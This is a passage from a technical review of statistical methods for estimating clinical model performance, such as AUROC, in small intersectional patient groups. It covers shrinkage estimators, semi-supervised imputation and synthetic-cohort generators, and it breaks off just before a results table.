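Gao and Gronsbell tested their method, Infairness, on a model that identifies depression from discharge summaries. They used MIMIC-III data on 872 patients with known outcomes and 28,766 without. Within each racial group, the method uses the patients with known outcomes to fit a regression that predicts depression from the model's score, its yes-or-no decision, and the patient's age, sex, marital status and insurance. It then fills in the missing outcomes with the regression's predictions and computes each group's error rates. The regression always includes the score and the decision, which keeps the error rates correct in large samples even if the rest of the regression is wrong.

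The study compared white with non-white patients. For the gaps in sensitivity and in false positive rate, the method cut the variance by at least 43.5%, which narrows an interval by about 25%. To get the same precision from reviewed patients alone, clinicians would have had to read about 670 more summaries, which would have taken up to 112 hours. Neither gap was statistically significant with any method. The study didn't measure AUROC, and its smaller group made up 27% of the patients, so it is only indirect evidence for a cell that makes up 1%.

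### When outcome predictions are worse in the rare group

A program that reads clinical notes may miss more cases in a rare group, perhaps because doctors write less about those patients. The effect depends on which patients' reviewed records are used to correct for the missed cases.

If they come from the cell itself, the estimate stays approximately unbiased and only the variance reduction shrinks. In the table above, the variance falls by 53% when the note search finds 90% of events and by 20% when it finds 60%.

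If the correction comes from all patients, the estimate for the cell can be wrong. In the delirium example, the program was 5 points too low in the cell. Suppose it was only 1 point too low across the whole hospital. The hospital-wide correction would then give 11% instead of 15%. The interval would also be narrower, because the correction would be based on many more reviewed patients.

In Gao and Gronsbell's simulations, an older method called beta calibration substantially underestimated the gap in sensitivity when the relation between score and outcome differed between groups. The method converts scores into outcome probabilities with a fixed type of formula and doesn't correct the result. Its 95% intervals included the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 reviewed patients, and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

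The same concern applies to a method with more impressive results. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) estimates how several models' scores are distributed among patients with the event and among those without it. The method alternates between estimating each unreviewed patient's probability of having the event and re-estimating the two distributions. With 20 reviewed and 1,000 unreviewed records, it reduced the error of AUROC estimates by a factor of 2.9 on average across five tasks, compared with using the reviewed records alone. For subgroups in MIMIC-IV, a Boston hospital database, it reduced the average error over four performance measures by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

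Twenty reviewed records are a very weak baseline, especially when divided into subgroups, and the method's overall advantage fell from 5.6-fold to 1.6-fold with 100 reviewed records. More importantly, the method applies one relation between scores and outcomes to every group. If a set of scores corresponds to a 30% risk for most patients but 15% in the cell, the method will assign the cell twice as many events as it should at those scores. The imputed outcomes follow the majority's pattern, so the method can miss the kind of failure that an audit of the cell is meant to find.

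Corrections within a cell require enough reviewed patients in that cell. Gao and Gronsbell found that coverage fell when the smallest group had about 40 reviewed patients, though it fell at least as much when they used only the reviewed records. A random sample of 872 patients might include only seven or eight Black women aged 80 or older, based on the earlier estimate of 84 in 9,806. The auditor can instead choose how many records to review in each group and sample at random within it, which Gao and Gronsbell say keeps their method valid. For a cell this rare, the auditor may not need a statistical method. About 250 of the 29,638 patients in the depression audit would belong to it, and clinicians could read all of their summaries in about 42 hours.

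## Borrowing information from related groups

When auditors can't get more patients or outcomes for a cell, neighbouring cells may still contain thousands of patients. If a model ranks patients well among White women over 70, Black men over 70 and Black women in their sixties, it probably ranks them fairly well among Black women over 70 too. Shrinkage applies this reasoning by pulling a noisy cell estimate towards a value predicted from other groups. A generator trained on patients from every group also borrows information, though less visibly. Borrowing assumes that the cells resemble one another, which is what the audit is meant to check.

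### The empirical Bayes estimate

Suppose the true AUROCs of the cells are normally distributed around an overall mean μ, with standard deviation τ. A cell's own estimate A has standard error SE. The best estimate of its true AUROC is then a weighted average:

shrunk estimate = w × A + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

The method is called empirical Bayes because the auditor estimates μ and τ from the same table of cells. Cochran's correction for noise, described earlier, gives τ².

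Take a cell with an estimate of 0.68 and a standard error of 0.066, in an audit with an overall mean of 0.80 and a τ of 0.03. The weight on the cell's own data is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0044), or 17%, so the shrunk estimate is 0.17 × 0.68 + 0.83 × 0.80, or about 0.78. The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of √w × SE, or 0.027. The answer depends heavily on τ:

| τ | Weight on the cell's own data | Shrunk estimate | 95% interval |
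|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 17% | 0.78 | 0.73–0.83 |
| 0.06 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.66–0.83 |
| 0.10 | 70% | 0.72 | 0.61–0.82 |
| No shrinkage | 100% | 0.68 | 0.55–0.81 |

If τ really is 0.03, borrowing reduces the typical error across cells from 0.066 to 0.027. Without borrowing, an auditor would need nearly six times as many patients in every cell for the same reduction. The gain is smaller when the cells differ more. With a τ of 0.10, the typical error falls only to 0.055.

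Small cells also make τ hard to estimate. With 32 cells like this one and a true τ of 0.03, about a quarter of audits would estimate τ as exactly zero and so assign every cell the overall mean. The intervals in the table treat μ and τ as known, so they are too narrow in practice. Herlihy and colleagues say they know of no standard way to build confidence intervals for this estimator or for the older, related James–Stein estimator.

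James and Stein published theirs in 1961. In the version that Herlihy and colleagues use, the weight is

w = 1 − (K − 3) / Q

or zero if that is negative, where K is the number of cells and Q is Cochran's statistic for variation between cells. If 32 cells vary just enough to be significant at the 5% level, Q is 45 and w is 0.36. Every cell gets the same weight, however many patients it has, whereas empirical Bayes shrinks small cells more than large ones. The James–Stein estimator is famous because, with normal errors of known size, it lowers the total squared error on average whatever the true values are. That guarantee covers the total and says nothing about any particular cell.

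### When the low estimate is true

Suppose that the model's true AUROC in the cell is 0.68. Over repeated samples, the shrunk estimate would still average 0.78, and about 95% of the time it would fall between 0.76 and 0.80. The estimated shortfall would average 0.02, when the real one is 0.12, and the interval would almost never include the true value. For the shrunk estimate to drop below 0.70, the cell's own measured AUROC would have to fall to 0.22, which is far worse than guessing.

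The cell's own estimate, although noisy, does better here. It would fall below 0.75 in 86% of samples, compared with less than 0.5% for the shrunk estimate. But it would also give false alarms, falling below 0.75 in 22% of samples if the true value were 0.80. In this example, shrinkage has the lower mean squared error only when the cell's true AUROC is between about 0.72 and 0.88.

Estimating τ from the data doesn't fix the estimate for the failing cell. If 31 cells have a true AUROC of 0.80 and one has 0.68, the standard deviation of the true values, τ, is only about 0.02. Even an auditor who knew τ exactly would shrink the failing cell's estimate to about 0.79. The average error over all 32 cells would still fall a lot, because the other 31 are alike. Most experiments on these methods report average error, so they can show a large improvement even when the estimate for the failing cell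 gets worse.

### Structured regression

Shrinking every cell's estimate towards one overall mean is often a mistake, because some differences between groups are predictable. In *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis*, the AUROC falls from 0.928 to 0.868 across the age bands as the event rate rises from 27% to 60%. Shrinking the estimate for a cell of very old patients towards the overall mean would make the model look better for them than it is.

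Herlihy and colleagues let the data choose the target. Their structured regression, published in 2024, predicts each cell's performance from a list of features:

- an indicator for each value of each attribute, such as female or over 80
- an indicator for each full cell, such as Hispanic women over 80
- explanatory features averaged over the cell, such as the number of previous hospital stays, and its outcome rates

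With four racial groups, four age bands and two sexes, that makes 10 attribute indicators and 32 cell indicators. The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ (prediction for cell − estimate for cell)² / SE² + λ × Σ |coefficient|

Dividing by the squared standard error gives more influence to cells with more precise estimates. The second term is a lasso penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. The cell indicators reproduce the separate estimates when λ is zero, and every cell gets the weighted mean when λ is very large. Cross-validation selects a value in between.

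The penalty in structured regression shrinks a failure confined to one intersection much more than one that affects a whole age group. If the overall mean is held at 0.80 and λ is chosen so that the penalty moves a single cell up to 0.08 toward the mean, a cell measured at 0.68 comes out at 0.76, and one measured at 0.75 comes out at 0.80. But if all eight cells in one age band measure 0.68, a single age coefficient can fit them all and is penalized only once, so each comes out at 0.69. This difference in shrinkage is reasonable if most failures affect whole attributes, but intersectional audits are done because some failures may be confined to intersections.

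Ordinary confidence intervals don't work for lasso estimates, which are deliberately biased, so Herlihy and colleagues use a procedure with two regressions. The lasso first selects features. A ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, then refits the model, penalising only the features the lasso left out. The procedure repeats both steps on data rebuilt from resampled residuals, which are the differences between the estimates and the fitted values.

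### The diabetes experiment

Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on the diabetes admissions described earlier. They trained the readmission model, a logistic regression, on a quarter of the data and treated its performance on the other 73,988 admissions as the truth. They then drew 20 test sets of 5,000 admissions and estimated six measures in each of the 32 cells: AUROC, accuracy, selection rate (the share of patients referred for extra care), false negative rate, false positive rate and the share of referred patients who were readmitted.

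Structured regression, empirical Bayes and James–Stein all had substantially lower average error than separate estimates, and the improvement was largest in cells of 25 patients or fewer. The three methods had similar error, though structured regression tended to do best in the small cells and empirical Bayes was marginally better in the large ones. The intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than those for separate estimates, and their coverage stayed close to the stated level.

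The experiment is limited evidence for using the method on AUROC. Herlihy and colleagues also tested whether adding features to the regression improved its fit, and for AUROC nothing did. The p-values ranged from 0.28 to 0.73, so there was no detectable variation between cells. If the true AUROCs barely differ, any method that pulls estimates towards a common value will do well. The experiment shows that shrinkage removes noise when there is little real variation between cells, but not how well the method finds a cell where the model fails.

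These p-values also don't show that performance is equal across groups. Herlihy and colleagues give this caution for the false negative rate, which had very wide intervals. For selection rate, false positive rate and accuracy, the tests did find differences between demographic groups, and the explanatory features didn't fully account for them.

### Why the number of patients is the wrong yardstick

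Structured regression needs a standard error for every cell, but a standard error estimated from a dozen patients is unreliable. Herlihy and colleagues therefore assume that each cell's estimate has variance σ²/n, where n is the number of patients in the cell and σ² is the same in every cell. They estimate σ² by bootstrapping each cell and averaging the results, with more weight on larger cells.

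This is reasonable for accuracy, because every patient contributes equally to it. It can be badly wrong for AUROC, because the variance depends mostly on the rarer class. Al Noman and colleagues give counts for intensive care patients in 30 groups defined by ethnicity, gender and insurance. The groups have between 9 and 817 patients but only between 1 and 101 deaths, with a median of five deaths. One group that is not small overall has five deaths.

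Three cells of 300 patients show the effect. Each has a measured AUROC of 0.68 in an audit with a mean of 0.80 and a τ of 0.03, and the standard errors come from the Hanley–McNeil formula at an AUROC of 0.80:

| Deaths | Standard error | Correct weight on the cell's own data | Correct shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.120 | 6% | 0.79 |
| 17 | 0.066 | 17% | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.036 | 41% | 0.75 |

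If the auditor assumes the same variance for all three cells, with a standard error of 0.066, all three get 0.78. This distorts the result most for the cell with 60 deaths. Its estimate is more than three standard errors below the mean, which is strong evidence of a problem, and the method discards much of that evidence. Since older patients die more often, the method would tend to shrink estimates for cells of older patients too much and those for cells of younger patients too little.

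Herlihy and colleagues point out that wrong variances only make structured regression less efficient, because its estimates still converge on the true values as the cells grow. That helps little in cells that stay small. The intervals around the separate estimates in their experiment also rely on the assumed variance. In the example above, such an interval would include the true value only about 72% of the time with 5 deaths and almost always with 60. Coverage averaged over many cells could still look acceptable. The assumption probably did less harm in the diabetes experiment than it would for intensive-care deaths, if readmission rates vary less between groups than death rates do.

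An auditor can fix this by calculating each cell's standard error with the Hanley–McNeil formula, using the cell's own counts of events and non-events and the overall AUROC. Using the overall AUROC also prevents a cell where the model ranks patients perfectly by luck from getting a standard error of zero and unlimited weight. The errors still won't be normally distributed in a cell with two or three deaths, and every method in this section so far relies on that approximation.

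### Modelling the scores instead of the AUROC

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fitted a second model, which they call an evaluation model, to the risk scores. It uses data from all groups at once to describe how the scores are distributed among patients with and without the outcome in each group. They then simulated scores from the fitted distributions and computed the AUROC from those.

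If the scores are normal, with means μ₁ for events and μ₀ for non-events and the same standard deviation σ, the AUROC has a simple form:

AUROC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / (σ√2) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.80 means that events score 1.19 standard deviations higher than non-events on average.

The simplest evaluation model adds up separate effects for sex, race, age and outcome. The outcome then raises the score by the same amount in every group, so μ₁ − μ₀ in the formula is constant and the AUROC is the same for all groups, whatever the data. The AUROC can differ only if the model includes interactions between outcome and group, other patient characteristics, or a spread that varies between groups.

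Miller and colleagues' own results bear this out. They used the same diabetes data, with 96,229 admissions as the truth and ten samples of 5,000, to predict whether a patient was ever readmitted for a diabetes-related problem. The ranges below cover different versions of the model and of the bootstrap:

| Evaluation model | Coverage of 95% AUROC intervals |
|---|---|
| None (separate estimates) | 95% |
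| Demographic groups and outcome only | 16–22% |
| With clinical characteristics added | 86–87% |
| With pairwise interactions added | 83–89% |
| With random effects | 86–88% |

Miller and colleagues describe the intervals as slightly overconfident, but even the best of them misses the true value about twice as often as it should. Their point estimates were often more accurate than estimates made separately for each group, especially in small groups. When Herlihy and colleagues ran the method in their 2024 comparison, its intervals were the narrowest of the three they tested, and its coverage was well below the stated level. Its point estimates were also less accurate than those from the simpler shrinkage methods. However, Herlihy and colleagues left the cell indicators out of their version, which may have worsened its results.

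Miller and colleagues advise checking whether the evaluation model predicts held-out scores better than a smooth curve fitted to each group separately, and returning to separate estimates where the curve predicts better. In their simulations, this check detected an oversimplified model whose AUROC estimates were much worse than separate ones. But a group with three deaths has almost nothing to hold out, so the check is least reliable for the small groups where auditors most need it.

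### Comparing notes between hospitals

Several hospitals often use the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses this to learn a typical value for each cell across hospitals, then shrinks each hospital's own estimate towards that value. Each hospital shares only its estimate and patient count for every cell, plus a figure for the variance.

The difference can be large for a group in which the model performs poorly. Suppose the other hospitals' results put the AUROC for Black women over 70 at 0.70, and true values vary between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.03. The estimate of 0.68 then moves to 0.70 instead of 0.78. A failure that recurs across hospitals still shows in the estimate, but one specific to a single hospital, perhaps because of how it codes diagnoses, remains mostly hidden.

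Within a hospital, SureMap describes a cell's performance as a sum of effects: one shared by all cells, one for each attribute, one for each combination of attributes and one for the cell itself. Each kind of effect has its own variance, which sets how strongly the method shrinks it. To choose those variances without setting patients aside, SureMap uses Stein's unbiased risk estimate. Measured in squared standard errors, the estimated error of a cell is

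(distance moved / SE)² − 1 + 2 × (weight on the cell's own estimate)

Without shrinkage, this figure equals 1, the error of the separate estimate. It is far too noisy to trust for one cell, so the method minimises the total over all cells. The method therefore has the same problem as before, because one failing cell among many hardly affects the total.

Khodak and colleagues tested the multi-client version on census data. They trained a model in California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then treated the other 49 states and Puerto Rico as 50 clients, with each client's data grouped by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, the method halved the typical client's error compared with separate estimates and had lower error for 48 of the 50 clients. On speech recognition data, it cut the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 for every client. It beat the single-client methods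 even when only two clients took part.

Neither of these tests is clinical, and they mainly measured the rates of wrong classifications and wrongly transcribed words. In a single-client test on hospital records of diabetes patients, SureMap had significantly lower error than its competitors, again mostly in small groups. The results exclude groups with fewer than 40 people in the full data, because there were no reliable true values to compare the estimates with. For AUROC, Khodak and colleagues calculate the variance from the number of patients in each class, m and n, which is better than using the total number of patients. They base it on a standard formula for a model that ranks at random, (m + n + 1) / 12mn. For 17 deaths and 283 survivors, this gives a standard error of 0.072, close to the 0.066 from Hanley–McNeil.

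Khodak and colleagues acknowledge the main danger, which is that shrinkage biases the results towards less disparity and could lead to overly optimistic conclusions about fairness. They recommend always looking at confidence intervals as well as the estimates. That helps only if the intervals allow for the bias, and the interval of 0.73 to 0.83 in the first example doesn't allow for it.

### Borrowing records that have no outcomes

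Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups*, borrow in a different way. Their method estimates false negative and false positive rates at a fixed threshold, and does not cover AUROC. It starts from an identity:

false negative rate in group = overall false negative rate × (group's share of missed events) / (group's share of all events)

Suppose the model misses 40% of events overall. If a group has 2% of all events but 3% of the missed ones, the model misses 40% × 3/2, or 60%, of that group's events.

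When a group has only a few events, its shares are hard to estimate by counting. The method models how likely a patient with given characteristics is to belong to the group and to have the event, then sums over all patients. A hospital can fit the model of group membership without outcomes or risk scores, so it can partly use records of other patients. A borrowing weight between 0 and 1 controls how much the model relies on those outside records, and the method uses the weight that best predicts group membership.

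However, the method assumes that two patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk whatever group they belong to. That could easily be false for a group whose illnesses doctors tend to underdiagnose. Wastvedt and colleagues report that their estimates still performed well in simulations that violated the assumption.

They applied the method to a model that an American health system used during the covid-19 pandemic to decide which patients to transfer to a dedicated hospital. They had 3,649 patients with risk scores and outcomes, and another 8,449 without. For Black patients, among whom the model had missed only 11 events, the new estimates were much more precise than the old ones. For American Indian and Alaska Native patients, who made up 1.5% of the sample, or about 55 people, the interval ran from 0 to 1.

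The method gave the outside records a weight of only 0.004, so the gain for Black patients came almost entirely from rewriting the formula and using more of the hospital's own data. Borrowing from outside records usually added little in simulations as well. A weight near zero is at least safe when outside records don't help, and it would be useful if other shrinkage methods reported their weights as clearly.

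### Methods from 2025 and 2026

More recent work keeps the same basic formula but improves its inputs. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines shrinkage with the prediction-powered estimates described earlier. The method first uses predicted outcomes to correct each group's estimate. It then shrinks the corrected estimate towards the value predicted by a regression on group characteristics, and can borrow more information from closely related groups than from distant ones.

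They tested it on a language model's accuracy on 34 types of question, using about 27 graded questions per type. Estimating accuracy separately for each type gave a typical error of 0.082. Shrinking the estimates towards a common mean barely reduced this error. Adding data on how often earlier models had answered each question correctly, and using the known grouping of the question types, reduced it to 0.059. Coverage was between 93% and 95% for every method.

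Plain pooling helped much less here than in the diabetes experiment, probably because the question types really differ in difficulty, so τ is large and the formula changes the estimates only slightly. Plain shrinkage helps most when groups differ least. When groups do differ, the improvement has to come from information that predicts how they differ.

An auditor could shrink each cell's AUROC towards the value that the case-mix calculation gives for that cell. This would preserve a difference like the one between age bands above, but it would still hide a fault in the predicted risks. Kawano and colleagues tested the method only on averages, such as the share of correct answers, so its performance on AUROC is unknown.

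They also offer a score for choosing between methods. Ordinary cross-validation overstates each method's error because the held-out estimates it uses for comparison are noisy too. The score subtracts the error due to that noise. On ratings of chatbot conversations, it ranked seven candidate methods correctly from a single sample. Using it on AUROC would be difficult in small cells, since five-fold cross-validation would leave three or four of 17 deaths in each fold.

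*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), a study of school test results, compares the intervals from a standard hierarchical model, which resembles empirical Bayes, with those from a model that adjusts how much it borrows. The standard model was efficient, but its intervals were too narrow. The adaptive model was somewhat less precise but had better coverage. In the smallest groups, with about two students per state, heavy borrowing still increased the error when the source differed from the group.

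Medical statisticians use similar models to estimate how well a treatment works in subgroups of a trial. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that handle one attribute at a time from those that fit all attributes together, and notes that regulatory guidance now proposes such methods. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) uses Bayesian modelling to test fairness in very small intersectional groups, where it describes bootstrap intervals as unreliable.

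Of these, *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) is the closest to a clinical AUROC audit. It compares two mortality models across 158 subgroups of intensive-care patients to find groups where the models' AUROCs differ. It calculates the variance from the events and scores in each group, and uses empirical Bayes only as a secondary analysis for small groups. Patients aged 80 or over with a heart condition had the highest value on an index that combines the gap between the models with the death rate. This group was too small to meet the study's standard for a high priority, but the study kept the result as a lead to follow up.

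That seems the right order for an audit meant to find failures. An auditor who wants to rely more on shrinkage can first simulate the audit with each cell's real counts, set one cell's true AUROC to 0.68, and count how often the method reports a problem in that cell. In the running example, empirical Bayes with a τ of 0.03 would almost never report one.

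## How a synthetic cohort is made for one patient group

Shrinkage adjusts a cell's AUROC after the auditor has measured it, whereas a generator uses other groups' data before the measurement. The generator learns from every group's records how patients who die differ from those who survive, then produces artificial patients for the cell. The auditor runs the clinical model on this synthetic cohort and computes the AUROC as usual.

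### The five steps and the data each may use

1. The auditor splits the real patients, keeping all records from one person together. One part trains the generator, a second serves to choose its settings, and a third stays unused until the checks at the end. Ideally, none of these patients helped to train the clinical model.
2. The generator trains on the first part only. It needs each patient's clinical data, group attributes and outcome, but not the clinical model's scores. The auditor shouldn't adjust it until the AUROC in the cell looks plausible, because that AUROC is the unknown quantity.
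3. The auditor requests patients, for example 1,000 Black women over 70 who died and 1,000 who survived. The ratio is a free choice, since AUROC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is.
4. The clinical model, with nothing retrained, scores the artificial patients.
5. The auditor computes the AUROC, treating the requested outcomes as the true ones.

The third step is easy with generators that accept attributes and outcomes as inputs. TimeDiff, which generates intensive-care records, doesn't accept them, so Ibrahim and colleagues had it produce the attributes and outcome along with the rest of the record, and discarded every record that didn't match the request. This is slow for rare patients. If a cell makes up 1% of patients and 5.51% of them die, only about one record in 1,800 describes a patient in that cell who died.

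The fifth step carries most of the risk. Nobody in a synthetic cohort has died, so "died" only describes what the auditor asked for. Suppose a share a of the requested deaths look like ordinary survivors, and a share b of the requested survivors look like ordinary deaths. If the true AUROC is A, the cohort gives

0.5 + (1 − a − b) × (A − 0.5)

If a is 20% and b is zero, a clinical model with a true AUROC of 0.80 scores 0.74 on the synthetic cohort. The generator's errors make the model look worse than it is, and generating more patients won't correct this.

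Researchers who test the whole procedure also need a reference value from real patients whose data the generator has never used. Two studies by the same group did not fully keep this separation. Ibrahim and colleagues trained Enhanced TimeAutoDiff, a generator of intensive-care records, on 45% of the patients and the clinical model on another 45%, but took the reference patients from the generator's 45%. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) generated chest CT images of patients with and without covid-19, and took their reference set from a pool in which about 72% of the images had been used to train the generator. In both studies, the synthetic cohort may therefore match the reference better than it would match new patients.

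The same research group avoided the problem in a third study, *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026). For their audit of rare groups, they trained a chest X-ray generator on 31,694 images and kept a separate reference set of 28,174 images out of all training and model selection.

### Why it can help without new patients

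In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, Boris van Breugel and colleagues proposed this use of synthetic data for tabular records and called it 3S Testing. They train the generator on the test set itself and accept that this adds no new information. They argue that the method can still help because the generator's errors can be smaller than the sampling noise in a handful of real patients, and because the generator can learn a pattern from the whole dataset and apply it to a small group.

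In their illustration, two classes of points lie along curves of the same shape, but one class has many points and the other has few. The generator learns the shape from the first class, so it needs the second only to learn how far the curve has shifted. In intensive care, a generator can learn how vital signs change before death from 45% of the eICU patients, which is about 51,000 people, of whom about 2,800 died. It then needs the 17 deaths in the cell only to learn how Black women over 70 depart from that pattern.

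Like shrinkage, this method borrows from other groups, and it fails in the same way when the cell differs from them. Suppose the clinical model's true AUROC is 0.80 in most groups but 0.68 in the cell. A generator that carries the general pattern over unchanged will produce a cohort in which the model's AUROC is 0.80, and adding a million synthetic patients would only make that wrong estimate more precise. With an empirical Bayes estimate, an auditor can see from the weight how much was borrowed. An auditor can't read this off a generator, because the borrowing is spread over all the parameters of a neural network.

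3S Testing can use any generator that accepts attributes as inputs. Van Breugel and colleagues chose CTGAN, in which one network produces records and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They generated enough synthetic records for each group to match the size of the largest group. Tuning took between 1.5 and 38 minutes per dataset on a single graphics card, so computing time is rarely an obstacle for tabular data.

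They also tried training the generator on the clinical model's own training data, which is usually larger. This is risky because a model often does better on people it was trained on, and it could also do better on synthetic copies of them. In their census data, the estimates for small groups were still mostly closer to the truth than those from the real test set, but an auditor with a reasonable test set has little reason to take the risk.

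### Enhanced TimeAutoDiff: records from intensive care

Ibrahim and colleagues represent each patient by their first 24 hours in intensive care. Each hour has four vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure) and four markers showing which of them are missing, for a total of 192 numbers per patient. The generator has two parts, which they train one after the other.

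The first part is an autoencoder. One network compresses the record x into a shorter code z, and another rebuilds the record from the code. Its loss is

reconstruction error + β × KL( q(z|x) ‖ p(z) )

The reconstruction error is a squared error for the vital signs and a cross-entropy for the yes-or-no markers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. This term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets how strongly.

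The second part is a diffusion model, which works on the codes. During training, a program mixes a code with random noise ε in a proportion that depends on a step number t. A network then predicts the noise from the mixture zₜ, the step number and the requested attributes c, which here are age group, sex, ethnicity and outcome. Its loss is the average squared error of that prediction:

average of ‖ ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c) ‖²

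The program makes each synthetic patient by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the predicted noise at each step. It then passes the final code through the autoencoder's second network, which outputs 24 hours of vital signs.

A technique called classifier-free guidance makes the result follow the request more closely. The network predicts the noise once with the attributes and once without them, and the program exaggerates the difference:

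guided prediction = prediction without c + s × (prediction with c − prediction without c)

A scale s above 1 yields patients more typical of the request. That is useful for sex or age, but it could exaggerate how much patients who die differ from survivors, which would raise the AUROC. The two image generators from the same group use scales of 7.0 and 7.5.

All of this comes from an earlier generator, TimeAutoDiff. The enhanced version adds two losses to each part. The first is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares a batch of B real codes x with B synthetic codes y:

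MMD loss = (1/B²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/B²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/B²) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The function k measures the similarity of two codes, which is 1 if they are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between real codes, 0.80 between synthetic codes, and 0.62 between real and synthetic codes. The loss is then 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.62 = 0.16, mostly because the synthetic patients are too alike. The loss is close to zero when the two distributions match. But if a cell makes up 1% of patients, a random batch of 100 contains on average one patient from it, so the loss does little to correct errors in that cell.

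The second addition is a smoothness loss, which Ibrahim and colleagues call consistency regularization. The program adds slight random noise δ to an input and penalises any change in the network's output:

smoothness loss = mean squared difference between f(x) and f(x + δ)

Each added loss has its own weight λ in the total:

enhanced loss = original loss + λ₁ × MMD loss + λ₂ × smoothness loss

Ibrahim and colleagues tried nine combinations of weights, using 0, 0.1 and 0.5, and tuned them separately for each dataset and prediction task.

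### CompDiff: composing a group that is missing from training

In the chest X-rays that Ibrahim and colleagues used for CompDiff, the rarest combinations of age, sex and race have between 47 and 92 training images, from 26 to 48 patients. For a particular disease, these groups often have no images at all. Most image generators take a text prompt, such as "80 year old Asian female" followed by the radiologist's findings, and their training includes no check that the image matches each part of the prompt.

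CompDiff removes the demographics from the prompt and encodes them separately:

1. One encoder turns age in years into a list of 256 numbers, and two others do the same for sex and race.
2. Three small networks combine the attributes in pairs: age with sex, age with race, and sex with race. A fourth merges the results into one summary of the whole combination.
3. The program joins each attribute's own encoding with that summary and converts it into a token, the unit of input that the image generator also uses for text. This gives one token each for age, sex and race, and a fourth for the combination.
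4. The four tokens join the 77 text tokens that guide the diffusion model.

During training, extra networks predict age, sex and race from the finished tokens, and their errors add to the loss. Another loss term keeps the summary close to the sum of the separate encodings, so that a new combination of attributes is represented near the encodings of those attributes. The model can then represent an older Asian woman using an age token learned from other older patients and a race token learned from younger Asian patients.

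The researchers tested altered versions of the method. When a single encoding replaced the three separate ones, a classifier could identify sex correctly from the images only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Removing the training signal on the tokens had almost the same effect. Replacing the pairwise networks with one general network made no consistent difference, so the evidence supports separate encoders and separately supervised tokens but not the pairwise design.

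To test how the generators handle demographic combinations missing from the training data, the researchers deleted the eight rarest combinations from one copy of the data and the next eight from another. In the first copy, every remaining patient over 80 was White, so a generator had to infer what the X-ray of a Black patient over 80 looks like from younger Black patients and older White ones. The researchers trained three generators three times on each copy. These were CompDiff, RoentGen-v2, which puts the demographics in the prompt, and FairDiffusion, which adjusts each group's weight during training.

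CompDiff's images were on average the closest to real ones in all 16 combinations, measured by a standard distance between image features from a network trained on radiology images. The advantage over RoentGen-v2 was clear, but the average difference from FairDiffusion was 1.25, with a 95% interval that just included zero. With features from a general image network, CompDiff led in 12 of the 16 combinations, and the intervals for its average differences from RoentGen-v2 and FairDiffusion both included zero. The combinations weren't wholly unseen, because the researchers chose which version of each generator to keep by comparing its output with real validation images from the deleted groups.

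Two radiologists, both co-authors of the study, also rated images from the 16 combinations without knowing which generator had produced them:

| Source | Realism (1 to 5) | Match with the requested findings (−2 to +2) | Chosen as most realistic in its set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompDiff | 4.17 | +0.47 | 48% |
| FairDiffusion | 4.13 | +0.01 | 37% |
| RoentGen-v2 | 2.36 | −0.05 | 7% |
| Real images | 4.92 | +0.75 | 92% |

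The match with the requested findings matters most for an audit, because an image that doesn't show the requested disease has the wrong label. CompDiff did significantly better on this measure than both competitors. The figure for real images is only a rough benchmark, because just 12 real images were rated and even those often didn't seem to match their own reports. The ratings are also weak evidence about any single combination, because the 92 sets of images were spread over 16 combinations.

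### Why a good training set can be a poor test set

Researchers usually judge synthetic patients by training a model on them and testing it on real patients. *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017) introduced this test as "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR). The TimeDiff paper, *Reliable Generation of Privacy-preserving Synthetic Electronic Health Record Time Series* (2023), used it for predicting deaths in hospital and compared the AUROC with that of a model trained on real patients. An audit does the reverse, "train on real, test on synthetic" (TRTS). A model trained on real patients is tested on synthetic ones, and its AUROC should be the same as on real patients. The difference between the two AUROCs is the TRTS gap, which counts as an error in either direction.

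A generator can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose a single measurement predicts death with an AUROC of 0.80, and the generator gets the averages for deaths and survivors right but makes the spread within each class 20% too small. A model trained on the synthetic patients still learns that higher values mean more risk, so it ranks real patients as well as any other model and the TSTR gap is zero. But the synthetic classes overlap less than the real ones, so a model tested on them gets an AUROC of 0.85 instead of 0.80.

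Ibrahim and colleagues give a similar explanation for their results. Generators tend to smooth the data, keeping common patterns and averaging out rare ones. A model in training can adapt to that, but a fixed model can't. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) adds that TRTS can give good results even when the generator covers only some kinds of patients, while TSTR can do so even when some of the patients it generates are unrealistic.

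These are the whole-population results for four generators, over two intensive-care databases and two tasks (predicting death and a stay of more than three days). The last column rates how easily a classifier tells synthetic patients from real ones, and lower is better throughout:

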